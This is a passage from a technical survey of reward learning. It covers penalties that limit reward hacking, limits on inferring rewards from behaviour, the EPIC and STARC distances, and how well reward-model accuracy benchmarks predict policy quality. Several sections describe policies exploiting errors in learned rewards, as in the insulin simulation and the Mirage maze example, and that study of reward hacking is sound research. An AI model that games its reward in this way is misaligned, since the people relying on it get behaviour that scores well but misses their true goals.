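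Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty compares which states policies visit, while the usual KL penalty compares only which actions they choose in each state. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two comparisons are equivalent. Over a longer task, slightly different actions can lead to very different states. In a simulation of insulin treatment, the learned reward gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy in its actions but let blood sugar drift far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can bound the loss of true reward.

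The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, with traffic and insulin results in thousands. Higher numbers are better.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Learned reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
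| χ² penalty on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

The second row includes hand-written stand-ins, and the chatbot's "true" reward is a larger reward model. Optimising without a penalty did much worse than the base policy in all five environments, although the two rewards were correlated under the base policy in each. The χ² penalty improved on the base policy in every environment. Its advantage over the KL penalty was small for the chatbot, and in the pandemic simulation a KL penalty on the states visited did better than the χ² penalty, at −10.24. These figures use the best penalty weight for each method, and choosing that weight by results requires the true reward.

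In the pandemic column, training on the true reward reached −2.65, so the penalty for moving away from the base policy prevented most of the possible improvement. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) covers tasks for which nobody has a good base policy. Its method optimises the current reward, then shows people the resulting behaviour next to that of a reference policy, which may be a poor one. It uses their preferences to correct the reward, then repeats the process. Each round adds data on what the optimised policy does, which lowers Ĉ without requiring the policy to stay near the old data.

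When a preference contradicts the original reward, the method favours lowering the reward of the rejected behaviour over raising that of the preferred one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues justify this by noting that most known cases of reward hacking involve rewards that are too high, which is also the error pessimism guards against. In tests on simulated tasks, the method needed substantially fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. With R2, the first round would show people one agent sitting in room T and another in room H. They would prefer H, and the method would then lower the reward for the one step that R2 gets wrong.

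## Can the error be made small with the data there is?

A regret bound is useful only if we can make the reward error small. Collecting more data isn't always enough, because some kinds of data carry no information about part of the reward.

### An expert who never varies

Suppose a person repeatedly chooses among three actions and always takes action 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that this is optimal if the rewards are (1, 0, 0), but also if all three rewards are ⅓. These two reward functions are ⅔ apart in L-infinity distance, so by the triangle inequality any estimate is at least ⅓ away from one of them, no matter how long we watch the person.

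If we know only that rewards lie between 0 and 1, then (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) are both possible, and no estimate can guarantee an error below ½. Guessing ½ for every action guarantees an error of at most ½ without any data, so even unlimited observation of the expert can't improve the guarantee. It can eliminate regret, though, because optimising the estimate (1, 0, 0) always leads to action 1, even though that estimate may be wrong by 1 for the other actions.

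The other distances between rewards have the same problem. The average error under the expert's visits depends on whether the reward of action 1 is 1 or ⅓, which the expert's choices don't determine. Canonicalisation removes the overall level, but (1, 0, 0) still rewards action 1 more than the others and the constant reward doesn't, so their STARC distance is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Watching someone who is still learning

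People who make mistakes reveal more about their rewards than people who always choose the best action. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a predictor that observes a learner, such as a film recommender observing a user who is still discovering which films they like. The learner sees its rewards and gradually improves, while the predictor sees only states and actions and revises its estimate of the rewards at each of T steps. The simplest version has a single state, so the predictor estimates one reward per action.

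The total error is the sum of the predictor's errors over all T steps, measured in one of three ways. The first is the best-response distance. The second converts each reward function into a Boltzmann policy, which takes action a with probability proportional to e^(βR(a)), and computes the KL divergence from the predictor's policy to the true one. This penalises estimates that make bad actions look likely. The third is the Euclidean or L-infinity norm of the difference between the rewards. The average error per step goes to zero if the total grows sublinearly (more slowly than T), but not if it grows in proportion to T.

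The results depend on the learner. For a no-regret learner, whose total regret grows sublinearly, a simple predictor keeps the best-response distance small. It assigns a reward of 1 to the learner's last action and 0 to the rest. Optimising this estimate repeats that action, so the predictor's losses are the learner's losses one step later. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the predictor's total loss is at most 1 plus the learner's regret.

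A small error cannot be guaranteed for the norms or the KL divergence. In the three-action example, the person who always takes action 1 is a no-regret learner, but the worst-case total L-infinity error is at least T/3.

With several states, the predictor copies the learner's last action in each state, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues state a bound equal to the number of states plus the learner's regret. They say that the same proof applies, but the two-room example suggests that it needs a further assumption. Suppose the learner goes left at once and has no regret. At the first step the predictor has seen nothing, so its guess is arbitrary. If it guesses "right", the resulting policy is stuck in room T and loses 99 over 100 undiscounted steps, while the bound is 3. The proof requires that a wrong action can be undone, as in the earlier results on imitation learning.

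A Boltzmann learner is more informative because it never settles on one action. It chooses according to the Boltzmann policy for its current estimate of the rewards, and that estimate approaches the truth. If the rewards are (1, 0, 0) and β = 1, the learner ends up taking action 1 about 58% of the time and each of the others 21% of the time. If the rewards are all equal, it takes each action a third of the time. The predictor can therefore tell the two cases apart by counting. If p_t(a) is the share of past steps on which the learner took action a, the estimate is

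$$R_t(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log p_t(a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a'}\log p_t(a')\Big) + \frac{\sigma}{|A|}$$

where σ is the sum of the true rewards. The predictor must know both σ and β, because the choices don't determine the level or the scale of the rewards.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that with probability 1 − δ, at every step t after the learner has tried every action,

$$\|R_t - R\|_\infty \le \frac{1}{\kappa_t}\left(\frac{2}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2|A|(T-1)/\delta)}{t-1}} + \frac{g(t-1)}{t-1}\right)$$

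The square-root term is the error from counting a limited number of choices, and g is the learner's own total error about the rewards so far. If g grows like √t, both terms shrink roughly like 1/√t, and the total error grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors.

This works only if κ_t, the smallest probability that either the learner's record or the true Boltzmann policy gives to any action, stays away from zero. That is a coverage condition. Relative to the learner's record, the policy with the largest coverage coefficient always takes the rarest action, and its coefficient is one divided by that action's share of the record. The factor 1/κ_t in the bound is at least that large, so it is large enough to cover every possible policy.

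The better the learner is at choosing, the more data the guarantee requires. With rewards of (1, 0, 0), 1/κ is at least 4.7 for β = 1 and about 22,000 for β = 10. Even if the learner knows its rewards perfectly, guaranteeing an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 310,000 steps for β = 1 and about 120 billion for β = 10. The learner with β = 10 also needs about 33,000 steps on average to try both inferior actions, and the guarantee doesn't cover errors before then.

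| Total error measured by | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| Best-response distance | at most the learner's regret plus a constant | conjectured to grow like √T |
| KL divergence | grows like T | conjectured to grow like √T |
| L-infinity distance | grows like T | grows like √T if κ stays away from zero |

The conjectures matter because they don't involve κ. For a single state, weaker versions already follow from the L-infinity result. Optimising an estimate with L-infinity error ε loses at most 2ε per step, and the KL divergence is at most 2βε. Summed over steps, both are therefore also sublinear, but with a factor of 1/κ.

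### Whose visits set the weights?

With several states, the predictor for a Boltzmann learner estimates action values Q*(s, a) instead of rewards. Its score is the mixed measure described earlier, the largest error over the actions in each state, with a weight on each state of

$$v_t(s) = \sqrt{\frac{N_{t-1}(s)}{t-1}}$$

where N_{t−1}(s) counts the learner's visits to s so far. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that this is fair, because a predictor has little to go on in a state that the learner has rarely entered. The square root makes the weighting gentler than a visit distribution. A state that takes up 1% of the learner's time has a weight of 0.1. If the learner's error in each state grows like the square root of its visits, the weighted total grows roughly like the number of states times √T, again with a factor of 1/κ for each state.

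The learner's weights are reasonable for judging a predictor, but a new policy may not visit the same states as the learner. The regret bound for action values averages their errors over the new policy's visits, so a guarantee for that policy requires another coverage assumption relating the learner's weights to those visits.

In the two-room example, all learning happens within one episode, so the learner chooses between left and right only once. The guarantee doesn't cover states in which the learner hasn't tried every action, so it doesn't cover S, the only state with a real decision.

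Boltzmann choices, like those of the entropy-regularised experts discussed earlier, do not determine potential shaping, which shifts all the action values in a state by the same amount. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by fixing the sum of the true action values in every state. That is reasonable for defining an error, but in practice nobody supplies those sums.

### What recorded data leave open

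In many applications, engineers have only a fixed set of recordings. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) considers two such datasets, one from an expert and one from a behaviour policy that may try other actions. Even unlimited recordings don't show where an action leads if the behaviour policy never takes it. Since the feasible reward set depends on those transitions, nobody can learn it exactly.

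Lazzati and colleagues instead bound the true feasible set from inside and outside, using every transition model that agrees with the data. The sub-feasible set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under all of these models, and the super-feasible set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under at least one. No learnable sets bound the true feasible set more tightly.

Suppose every recording of the two-room example goes left, so nobody knows where "right" leads. The true reward is in the sub-feasible set, because no destination could be better than H. A reward of 10 for the act of going right is outside even the super-feasible set, because the act alone is worth more than the expert's return of 9. R2, which assigns 2 to each step in room T, is in the super-feasible set but not the sub-feasible set. The expert is optimal under R2 if "right" also leads to H but not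 if it leads to T, and more recordings of going left can't show where "right" leads.

Rewards that are certain to be feasible have a serious limitation when all the data come from the expert. Suppose that going right truly earns an immediate reward of 1 and then nothing, so the expert still goes left. The data can't rule out that going right also leads to H, which would make right worth 10 and left only 9, so the true reward is not in the sub-feasible set. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, in every state the expert visits, a reward in the sub-feasible set must give the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action. Such a reward can't describe an expert who gives up something now for something better later. They note that this brings inverse reinforcement learning close to behavioural cloning. In this example, recordings of someone going right and staying in room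 T would remove the restriction.

At each step of an episode, their distance between two rewards adds the average absolute error under the behaviour policy's visits to the largest error on state-action pairs that the policy never reaches. It then sums over the steps and divides the total by the largest absolute value in either reward function. If every recording goes left, R2's error in room T still counts in full. The method can use a maximum outside the data because the sub- and super-feasible sets already allow for everything that could happen there.

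Replacing the average with a maximum everywhere costs more data. For episodes of H steps, let Z be the number of combinations of state, action and step that the behaviour policy can reach, and let ρ be the smallest probability of reaching one of them. Ignoring logarithms and the data needed to see each combination at least once, the proven numbers of recordings are of order

$$\frac{H^3 Z S}{\varepsilon^2} \quad\text{for the mixed distance,} \qquad \frac{H^4 S}{\rho\,\varepsilon^2} \quad\text{for the L-infinity version}$$

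where S is the number of states. If H is 10, Z is 1,000 and the rarest combination occurs in one episode in a million, the second number is 10,000 times the first. The weaker distance doesn't avoid that cost for someone who wants a guarantee in every state, though, because bounding the value loss from the mixed distance also requires dividing by ρ.

With high probability, a pessimistic version of their algorithm produces an estimated sub-feasible set that contains only feasible rewards and an estimated super-feasible set that contains all of them, even before the estimates are accurate. An engineer can then classify a candidate reward as feasible if it is in the first set, infeasible if it is outside the second, and undecided otherwise. However, the sub-feasible set always contains the useless zero reward, as well as a reward of 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others, which only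 makes the optimiser copy the expert. Zhao and colleagues used pessimism for a different purpose, to keep individual rewards from being too high.

### When the model of the human is wrong

The promise of Boltzmann learners, whose mistakes reveal their preferences, depends on people making mistakes in the way the model assumes. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared inference that uses the right model of a simulated person's irrationality with inference that always assumes a Boltzmann policy. Using the wrong model harmed inference far more than the differences between kinds of irrationality did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a reward at the bottom of a grid because they can't see the one at the top. Someone who assumes a Boltzmann policy can explain this only by concluding that the bottom reward isn't much worse than the top one.

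Since no model of people will be perfect, it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to only a slightly wrong reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give a mostly hopeful answer. They describe a reward by parameters θ and measure its error by the squared Euclidean distance between the learned and true parameters. They don't use regret, because the test environment is unknown and some environments amplify small reward errors. They measure the error in the human model by the KL divergence from the person's policy to the assumed one, using either the maximum over all states and parameters or the average over the states the person visits.

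Hong and colleagues show that with continuous actions, the reward error can be very large even when the worst-case divergence is tiny. For any dataset, they construct a person whose policy is almost identical to the model and for whom every recorded action is the most likely one, but the squared reward error is more than half the largest possible. The construction changes the policy only at the recorded actions, where it gives the probability density very tall spikes. These spikes are too narrow to hold much probability, so they hardly change the divergence, but they completely change the fit to the data. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist.

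The good news requires two assumptions. One is that a single set of parameters fits the data best. The other is strong log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the parameters, curves downwards at a rate of at least c everywhere. Under these assumptions,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta\|_2^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\text{KL divergence in state } s\big]$$

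where θ̃ is the learned parameter vector, and the average on the right is over the states the person visits. The left side is squared, so reducing the divergence by a factor of four halves the guaranteed reward error.

Like κ, the constant c depends on coverage, because a person who hardly ever takes the worse action reveals little about how much worse it is. In a Boltzmann choice between two actions with β = 1, the curvature with respect to the reward difference θ is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the better action. This is 0.2 when θ = 1 but only 0.000045 when θ = 10. If differences up to 10 are possible, the factor 2/c is therefore at least 44,000.

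Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence when a person misunderstands the dynamics or discounts the future differently from the model. The bounds are proportional to the discrepancy, but can be very loose. For discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91, two actions and rewards of up to 1, the bound is 4.4, while the actual divergence in state S of the two-room example is below 0.0001.

In their experiments, the reward error fell steadily as the model improved. They simulated short-sighted people and people who underestimate how often their moves go wrong, and cloned a policy from ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. But the main tests on grids and the landing game each had only one unknown number to learn, the reward at a goal or the position of a landing pad, so shaping and the other ambiguities of a full reward function could not arise.

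### Why a small mistake can reverse a reward

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They call a model of behaviour ε-robust to a mistake if, despite the mistake, every reward that fits the observed behaviour under the model is within ε of the true reward. The definition also has three technical conditions. Their main distance is a version of STARC that runs from 0 to 1. They prove that if the assumed discount factor is wrong at all, the usual noisy models are not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, provided that actions sometimes matter. The same is true if the assumed transition probabilities are wrong.

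The two-room example shows how this happens. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with a discount factor of 0.9 has the original true reward, so left is worth 9 more than right. A learner who assumes a factor of 0.91 might learn a reward of −91 for entering H and about 9.89 for each later step there. Under the assumed factor, this reward makes left worth 9 more than right, so it fits the person's choices perfectly. But under the correct factor of 0.9, it makes left worth about 2 less than right, so an optimiser goes right. The STARC distance between the learned and true rewards is then 1, the maximum.

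The large numbers are potential shaping for a discount factor of 0.91. They cancel under that factor, but a small part of them remains under 0.9. We can make this remainder as large as we like by scaling up the shaping.

An engineer who also trains the agent with 0.91 avoids the damage in this case. More generally, suppose a Boltzmann-rational person's choices are known exactly and the learned reward reproduces them under the assumed model. Then the person's most likely action in each state is best both for the person and under the learned reward, so a policy trained on that reward with the same wrong assumptions in the same environment has no regret. The mistake becomes dangerous when somebody corrects the assumptions or uses the reward in a different environment.

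Hong and colleagues rule this example out by assuming that only one set of parameters fits the data. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases. They also criticise strong log-concavity as an opaque condition that Hong and colleagues leave mostly unexamined. Hong and colleagues do give an intuition for the condition and a simple navigation problem where it fails, and they argue that many natural biases satisfy it.

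The two papers' conclusions would differ even if a single reward fitted best, because they use different distances. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 goes left 50.2% of the time if staying in room H is worth 0.001 per step, and 49.8% of the time if it is worth −0.001. A modelling error of half a percentage point can therefore reverse the sign of the learned reward. The parameter differs by only 0.002 between these two rewards, which supports the hopeful view, but the STARC distance between them is 1.

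Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, for any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, arbitrarily small changes in a policy can produce STARC errors as close to 1 as we like. Both papers' results can hold for a person who is nearly indifferent, since the regret is then tiny but the normalised regret can be 1.

An engineer who knows more about the reward can rule out both examples. A limit on the size of rewards excludes the −91, and a lower limit on the range of returns excludes the indifferent person. Hong and colleagues' result is therefore more relevant when the reward has a few meaningful parameters with known limits, and Skalse and Abate's is more relevant when the reward function could take almost any form.

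### Errors that depend only on the prompt

The part of the error that does not shrink is sometimes harmless. One example is an offset that depends only on the prompt, which Lee and colleagues remove by subtracting each prompt's average reward. In a single-step task, this centring is the same as VAL canonicalisation, because the average it subtracts is the reference policy's value.

Lee and colleagues distinguish pointwise training, which fits the scores themselves, from pairwise training, which fits the differences between scores within a prompt. Their theory assumes that the model can represent everything in the scores except perhaps the offsets. For a finite set of candidate score functions, the pointwise guarantee, unlike the pairwise one, includes a term that more data don't remove. That term is proportional to the smallest squared error that any candidate can achieve, even if the offsets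 cause all of that error.

If a reward model cannot represent a per-prompt offset, pointwise training can teach it the wrong ranking. Suppose the model can use only the length of a response, and a long response is worth 1 less than a short one. Half the prompts are popular, and raters add 10 points to every response to those prompts. The reference model gives long responses to 90% of the popular prompts and 10% of the others. Long responses then score 8 on average and short ones score 1, so pointwise training teaches the model to prefer long responses. Within each prompt, a long response still scores 1 less than a short one, so pairwise training correctly teaches the model to prefer short responses.

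Training on differences works less well, though, when few of them are informative. In a simulation with 200 prompts and eight responses each, Lee and colleagues varied how often the responses to a prompt differed in the one feature that mattered. If each response has a 2% chance of differing from the usual choice, only about 30 of the 200 prompts contain a useful comparison. Pointwise training can also compare responses across prompts, and without offsets it had lower regret than pairwise training in all eight runs at every positive rate tested. At the 2% rate, pairwise training had lower regret once the offsets were large enough.

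They also trained linear scorers on 800 prompts, using a small Llama model's internal representations of its own responses. Three existing reward models supplied the scores. With at least 64 scored responses per prompt, pairwise training gave significantly lower regret for all three. With 512, it reduced regret by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. These figures treat the reward models' scores as the true reward, including any errors in them.

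## Which measures predict performance in experiments?

Regret bounds describe the worst case, so a measure with a weak bound may still track regret closely on the rewards that people learn in practice. To check this, researchers take a task with a known true reward, train policies on several imperfect versions of that reward, and compare the policies' true returns with each measure's predictions.

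### Four learned rewards in a maze

Gleave and colleagues did this in PointMaze, the simulated task in which an agent moves around a wall to reach a goal. They learned the reward in four ways. Regression was fitted to the true reward of individual transitions, and preference learning to comparisons between five-step clips. The other two methods were versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), both trained on 100,000 steps of expert demonstrations. One version lets the reward depend only on the state, and the other lets it depend on the action too. A program with access to the true reward supplied all the labels, so they contained no human error.

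They then measured each reward's distance from the true reward under three coverage distributions. One came from a policy that acts at random, one from an expert, and one from a mixture of the two policies with a 5% chance of switching between them at each step. Finally, they trained new policies on each reward with nine random seeds, both in the original maze and in one where the wall had moved.

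The table gives EPIC distances (multiplied by 1,000) and average true returns. The last row is a reward that Gleave and colleagues wrote by hand so that the distances would be misleading.

| Reward | EPIC, random visits | EPIC, expert visits | EPIC, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
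| Preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Leaving Mirage aside for now, EPIC ranks the four learned rewards in the same order in every column, and each reward's distance varies by less than a factor of two across columns. The two rewards that produce good policies are at least five times closer to the true reward than the two that don't. The distances also predict the returns in the second maze, even though Gleave and colleagues computed them only in the first.

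The two AIRL rewards are an especially useful test because both looked good when judged by the policies AIRL trained alongside them. Yet both are far from the true reward in EPIC distance, even when it is computed under the expert's visit distribution.

The other two distances depend more on the coverage distribution. Under random visits, the NPEC distance from the true reward is 96 times as large for the state-only AIRL reward as for the preference reward, but under expert visits it is only twice as large. For ERC, which uses the correlation between episode returns, the same ratio falls from 22 to about 1.5.

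That is good evidence that EPIC is more stable, but weaker evidence that it predicts performance better. ERC also ranks the four rewards the same way in all three columns. NPEC swaps only the two AIRL rewards under expert visits, and this may be noise because its confidence intervals there are so wide (723 to 4,378 for one of the two). All three distances therefore separate the good pair from the bad pair every time. With only four rewards in two obvious groups, the experiment can't distinguish an excellent predictor from a decent one. Gleave and colleagues also followed the rewards during learning and found that, under the mixture, all three distances closely tracked the regret of policies trained on the unfinished rewards.

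They also tested four deliberately bad coverage distributions. They report that EPIC's ranking changed under one of these, but their average distances show that it changed under two. The worse case confined a random policy to a small square away from the goal. In this case, Regression, the closest reward in the table above, had a distance of 705, while the AIRL reward with the worst returns had a distance of 558.

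A distance that predicts performance is useful only if it takes less time to compute than training the policies would. In the simpler PointMass task, Gleave and colleagues estimate that training three policies on each of five rewards would take about four hours. EPIC took less than half that time, but NPEC took longer.

### The mirage

Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one "mirage" state, where it is higher than at the real goal. A policy trained on it scores −30.4, about as bad as one trained on the worst learned reward. Mirage is the PointMaze version of R2, the reward that sends the agent into the wrong room.

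Under expert visits, Mirage's EPIC distance from the true reward is 0.05, the same as the estimated distance from the true reward to itself, because the expert heads straight for the goal and almost never passes the mirage. Random visits aren't much better for detecting the error. The mirage is far from the start and on the other side of the wall, so a random policy rarely gets there, and the distance is 17, less than half that of the regression reward.

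The mixture does reveal the problem, because its expert steps take the agent around the wall and its random steps make it wander off from there. The distance rises to 397, so Mirage looks about as bad as the state-only AIRL reward.

Gleave and colleagues computed EPIC under seven distributions, including the four bad ones. Under six of the seven, Mirage was closer to the true reward than any learned reward was, although it was one of the two worst rewards to optimise. NPEC and ERC also gave it small distances under expert visits. Canonicalisation can't help here, because the error doesn't come from scale or shaping.

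Gleave and colleagues point out that any method that treats the reward as a black box can only predict behaviour on the transitions it tests. This limit also applies to an L-infinity distance estimated from samples. However, training a new policy on the reward did find the mirage.

Nobody knows how often learned rewards contain such mirages. We can't tell from the PointMaze experiment, because its four learned rewards behaved well under all three ordinary distributions and Mirage is an example built to fail.

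### Thousands of random environments

Skalse and colleagues used far more rewards in much smaller environments. They generated random MDPs with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, in which each action can lead to only some of the states. They then generated several random rewards for each MDP and compared regret with 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards. The measures combined different canonicalisations, normalisations and final distances.

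| Canonicalisation | Normalisation and distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|
| VAL (a STARC distance) | Sum of absolute values | 0.873 |
| VAL (a STARC distance) | Euclidean | 0.856 |
| DARD | Euclidean | 0.782 |
| EPIC | Euclidean | 0.778 |
| EPIC | Weighted sup norm, then plain sup norm | 0.052 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in regret that a straight-line fit explains. This share is about 76% in the first row, 61% for ordinary EPIC and less than 1% in the last row. VAL did better than EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of 42 combinations when both used the same normalisation and final distance. Eight of the ten best measures used VAL.

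The other two used a version that removes shaping but keeps S'-redistribution. This version did as well as full VAL only with norms that weight each transition by its probability. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the weighting has much the same effect as removing S'-redistribution, because it gives impossible transitions no weight and unlikely ones little.

The same idea probably explains the 0.052. An MDP of this size has 32 × 4 × 32 = 4,096 combinations of state, action and next state, and most of them can't happen. EPIC's canonicalisation leaves arbitrary values on these impossible transitions, and a single such value can determine an unweighted sup norm. This is a serious problem for a sup norm computed over every combination, but it is little evidence about the largest error over transitions that can occur.

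Small random MDPs have advantages for this kind of test. Skalse and colleagues compare optimal policies, so a poor result can't come from an optimiser that got stuck. The large number of pairs also makes it unlikely that VAL's lead is due to chance. The distance mostly predicted ordinary regret, which is a stricter test than the STARC theorems, since they use a broader kind of regret.

But a random reward isn't much like a learned one. A learned reward usually fits its training data well and has its worst errors where it had little data. To judge one, an evaluator needs a measure that works at distances close to zero, but a correlation over random pairs also rises when a measure separates moderately bad rewards from terrible ones. Random transitions may also miss the structure of real tasks, such as a wall that keeps most policies away from one region. The environments are also small enough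 to compute everything exactly, and the same group's estimates in the Reacher task showed that STARC can become noisy in a larger one. Skalse and colleagues describe their experiments as "indicative, but not conclusive" about which STARC distance works best.

### Accuracy on preference pairs

People who train language models rarely compute any of these distances. They usually report accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher.

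Accuracy is an average-case measure. In a single-step task, it has some of the advantages of canonicalisation, because rescaling the scores or adding a constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change which response scores higher. But accuracy ignores the size of a mistake and depends on where the pairs come from.

In the earlier maths example, the reward model overrates a few wrong answers. It scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one 99.9% of the time, yet best-of-10,000 sampling with it almost always returns a wrong answer.

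Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the performance of the policy optimised against it. Human preferences can't be queried as a function, so they treated one reward model as the true reward. They credit this approach to earlier work, including *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), which they also cite for the observation that optimising an imperfect reward model can worsen true performance.

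Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, reversing a different share of the preference labels for each. Each of the ten served as the "gold" reward in turn, with the other nine as imperfect versions, which gives 90 pairs. They optimised a language model against each reward model, once with best-of-n sampling and once with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, without a KL penalty. Their measure of success was

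$$\frac{J_{\text{gold}}(\hat\pi) - J_{\text{gold}}(\pi_0)}{J_{\text{gold}}(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J_{\text{gold}}(\pi_0)}$$

where π₀ is the starting model, π̂ is the model trained on the imperfect reward, and π_gold is the model that the same optimiser produces from the gold reward. A value of 1 means that nothing was lost by using the imperfect reward.

Accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used set of preference pairs, correlated with this score at 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.64 under PPO. Choosing the most accurate reward model was therefore better than guessing, but often didn't give the best policy. This method scored 0.63 under best-of-n and 0.52 under PPO, on a scale where always picking the best policy scores 1 and always picking the second best scores 0.5.

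These numbers come from fairly favorable conditions, because the reward models all had the same architecture and differed mainly in how many labels were reversed at random. Reward models used in practice also differ in their training data and base models, so their errors are less likely to look like random noise.

Even here, equally accurate reward models behaved differently. To explain what one would expect, Wen and colleagues assume that the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with standard deviations σ_R and σ. One extra point of learned reward is then worth on average

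$$w = \frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma^2}$$

points of true reward. They compute the relation between w and accuracy numerically, but it also has a simple form:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\arccos\sqrt{w}}{180^\circ}$$

When accuracy is 60%, only about one tenth of any gain in learned reward is a gain in true reward. The share is half at 75% accuracy and about nine tenths at 90%. In this model, selecting harder for learned reward always raises the average true reward, but more slowly than it raises the learned reward.

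The experiments didn't always follow this pattern. When the gold reward was the model trained on clean labels, the gold score hardly fell as best-of-n drew more samples. When the gold reward was a model trained with 15% of labels reversed, the gold score declined noticeably for nearly all the imperfect rewards. Independent normal noise can't produce such a decline. You can't tell from accuracy alone which kind of error a reward model has.

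### Stronger optimisers need accuracy elsewhere

Wen and colleagues also varied the test pairs by ranking several responses to each prompt by gold reward and pairing responses from different parts of the ranking. For best-of-n, accuracy was most informative when the preferred response came from the middle and the rejected one from lower down. For PPO, the best test set paired responses near the top with responses from the middle.

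Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method moves the policy. PPO optimises more aggressively, so its policy gives responses that best-of-n would rarely find, and the reward model has to score those accurately. This fits the coverage bounds, in which the errors that matter are those under the trained policy's visit distribution.

Testing a reward model on responses from the language model being optimised didn't reliably improve predictions in these experiments. For best-of-n, the rank correlation was 0.64 with those responses and 0.75 with RewardBench's original ones, which came from various models. For PPO, the correlation was slightly higher with the language model's own responses, at 0.65 against 0.61. One possible reason is that a model's responses before training don't show how it will respond afterwards.

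How well accuracy predicts performance also depends on the prompts. Accuracy on maths prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with success on maths prompts under best-of-n, but only 0.15 under PPO. Wen and colleagues suspect that different kinds of prompts influence each other during PPO training.

Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from about 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and 0.67 for PPO. For a fixed number of responses, collecting more per prompt was generally better than adding prompts. However, the extra responses brought no significant benefit under PPO when the number of human comparisons was the limit.

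In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found a larger gap between the two optimisers. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In most domains, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four. They tested 113 reward models by using each to choose among 16 responses from the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT on seven tests of maths, coding, knowledge and other skills. The correlation between benchmark score and average test result was 0.87.

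In one domain of the benchmark, Ties, the score also depends on the size of the gaps. For a prompt such as "Name a color of the rainbow", the gap between right and wrong answers should exceed the spread among the right ones. The Ties score was less correlated with the test results than the scores from most other domains, which Malik and colleagues attribute to the tests not requiring this skill.

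They then used 17 of the reward models to train the same language model with PPO, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. The weakest reward models gave worse results. Between benchmark scores of about 50 and 68.5, however, more accurate reward models brought no visible improvement, and results stayed close to the 60.3 of a comparable existing model.

There are two reasons to be careful with this result. The 113 reward models in the best-of-16 test varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get. For PPO, Malik and colleagues report the best intermediate checkpoint across a variety of settings. If a policy improves at first and then gets worse by exploiting errors in its reward, the best checkpoint comes from before the decline, so the reported results may not show differences between reward models.

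### What human voters preferred

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge the finished language models instead of using a stand-in for the true reward. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each of nine popular reward models, they paired the response it scored highest, labelled "chosen", with another of the 16, labelled "rejected". They then trained a separate copy of the Llama model on each reward model's pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from such pairs without further use of the reward model.

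The nine copies then competed on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers. After 12,190 votes, the ratings ranged from 1,172 to 1,216, with the untrained Llama model at 1,178. On the Elo scale used in chess, a 44-point difference means winning about 56% of comparisons. Four copies rated slightly below the untrained model, though within the margin of error. The copy trained with the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters, had the lowest rating.

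Accuracy on a separate set of human preferences predicted these ratings best, with a correlation of 0.77. Less detailed measures did much worse. For example, a reward model's ability to rank 20 existing language models correctly had almost no correlation with the ratings. RewardBench scores were negatively correlated with them.

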